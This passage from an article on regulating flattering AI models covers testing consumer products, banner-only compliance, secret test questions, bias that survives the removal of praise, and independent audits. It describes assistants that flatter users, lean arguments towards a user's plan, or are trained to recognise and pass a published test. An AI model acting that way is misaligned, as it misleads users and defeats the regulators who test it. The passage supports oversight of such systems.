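Regulators would also need to test the products that customers use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent most of their messages through companies' interfaces for programmers, but collected some replies from ChatGPT itself. The consumer product may have a different system prompt, and it can draw on memories of the user. A test of default behaviour should therefore use new accounts with unchanged settings, and some accounts with a history of use.

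### Complying in form only

Adding a notice is the easiest way for a company to satisfy a rule without changing much. A permanent banner would meet the attorneys general's request for on-screen warnings even if the assistant kept flattering people. This is a good reason to judge companies by their assistants' replies.

A company could also train its assistant to pass a published test. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. In case the model recognises the test anyway, auditors would also need to examine real conversations, with strict protection for users' privacy.

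A company could also remove an assistant's compliments without removing its bias towards the user's ideas. An assistant that never says "great idea" can still list four reasons for a user's plan and only one against. A test that looked only for praise would miss this, so it is useful to count the arguments on each side.

If a rule covers only the default setting, a company can keep that setting candid and press users to leave it. Willis described banks doing this with overdraft protection. Under New York's law, a company could repeatedly invite adults to verify their age and present the flattering version as a reward. Regulators could ask companies to report how many users leave the default and what prompts they saw beforehand. A high number wouldn't prove misconduct, since many adults might want to leave, but investigators could use it to decide where to look.

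An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The product can also change overnight, so an annual inspection is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the year. The attorneys general asked for audits that state and federal regulators could review, and asked that outside researchers be free to publish results without the company's approval. They also asked companies to log incidents publicly and disclose the specific changes they made in response. Repeating the same tests after every significant update, including changes to the system prompt, would make it much harder for a company to pass an inspection and then quietly restore the flattery.
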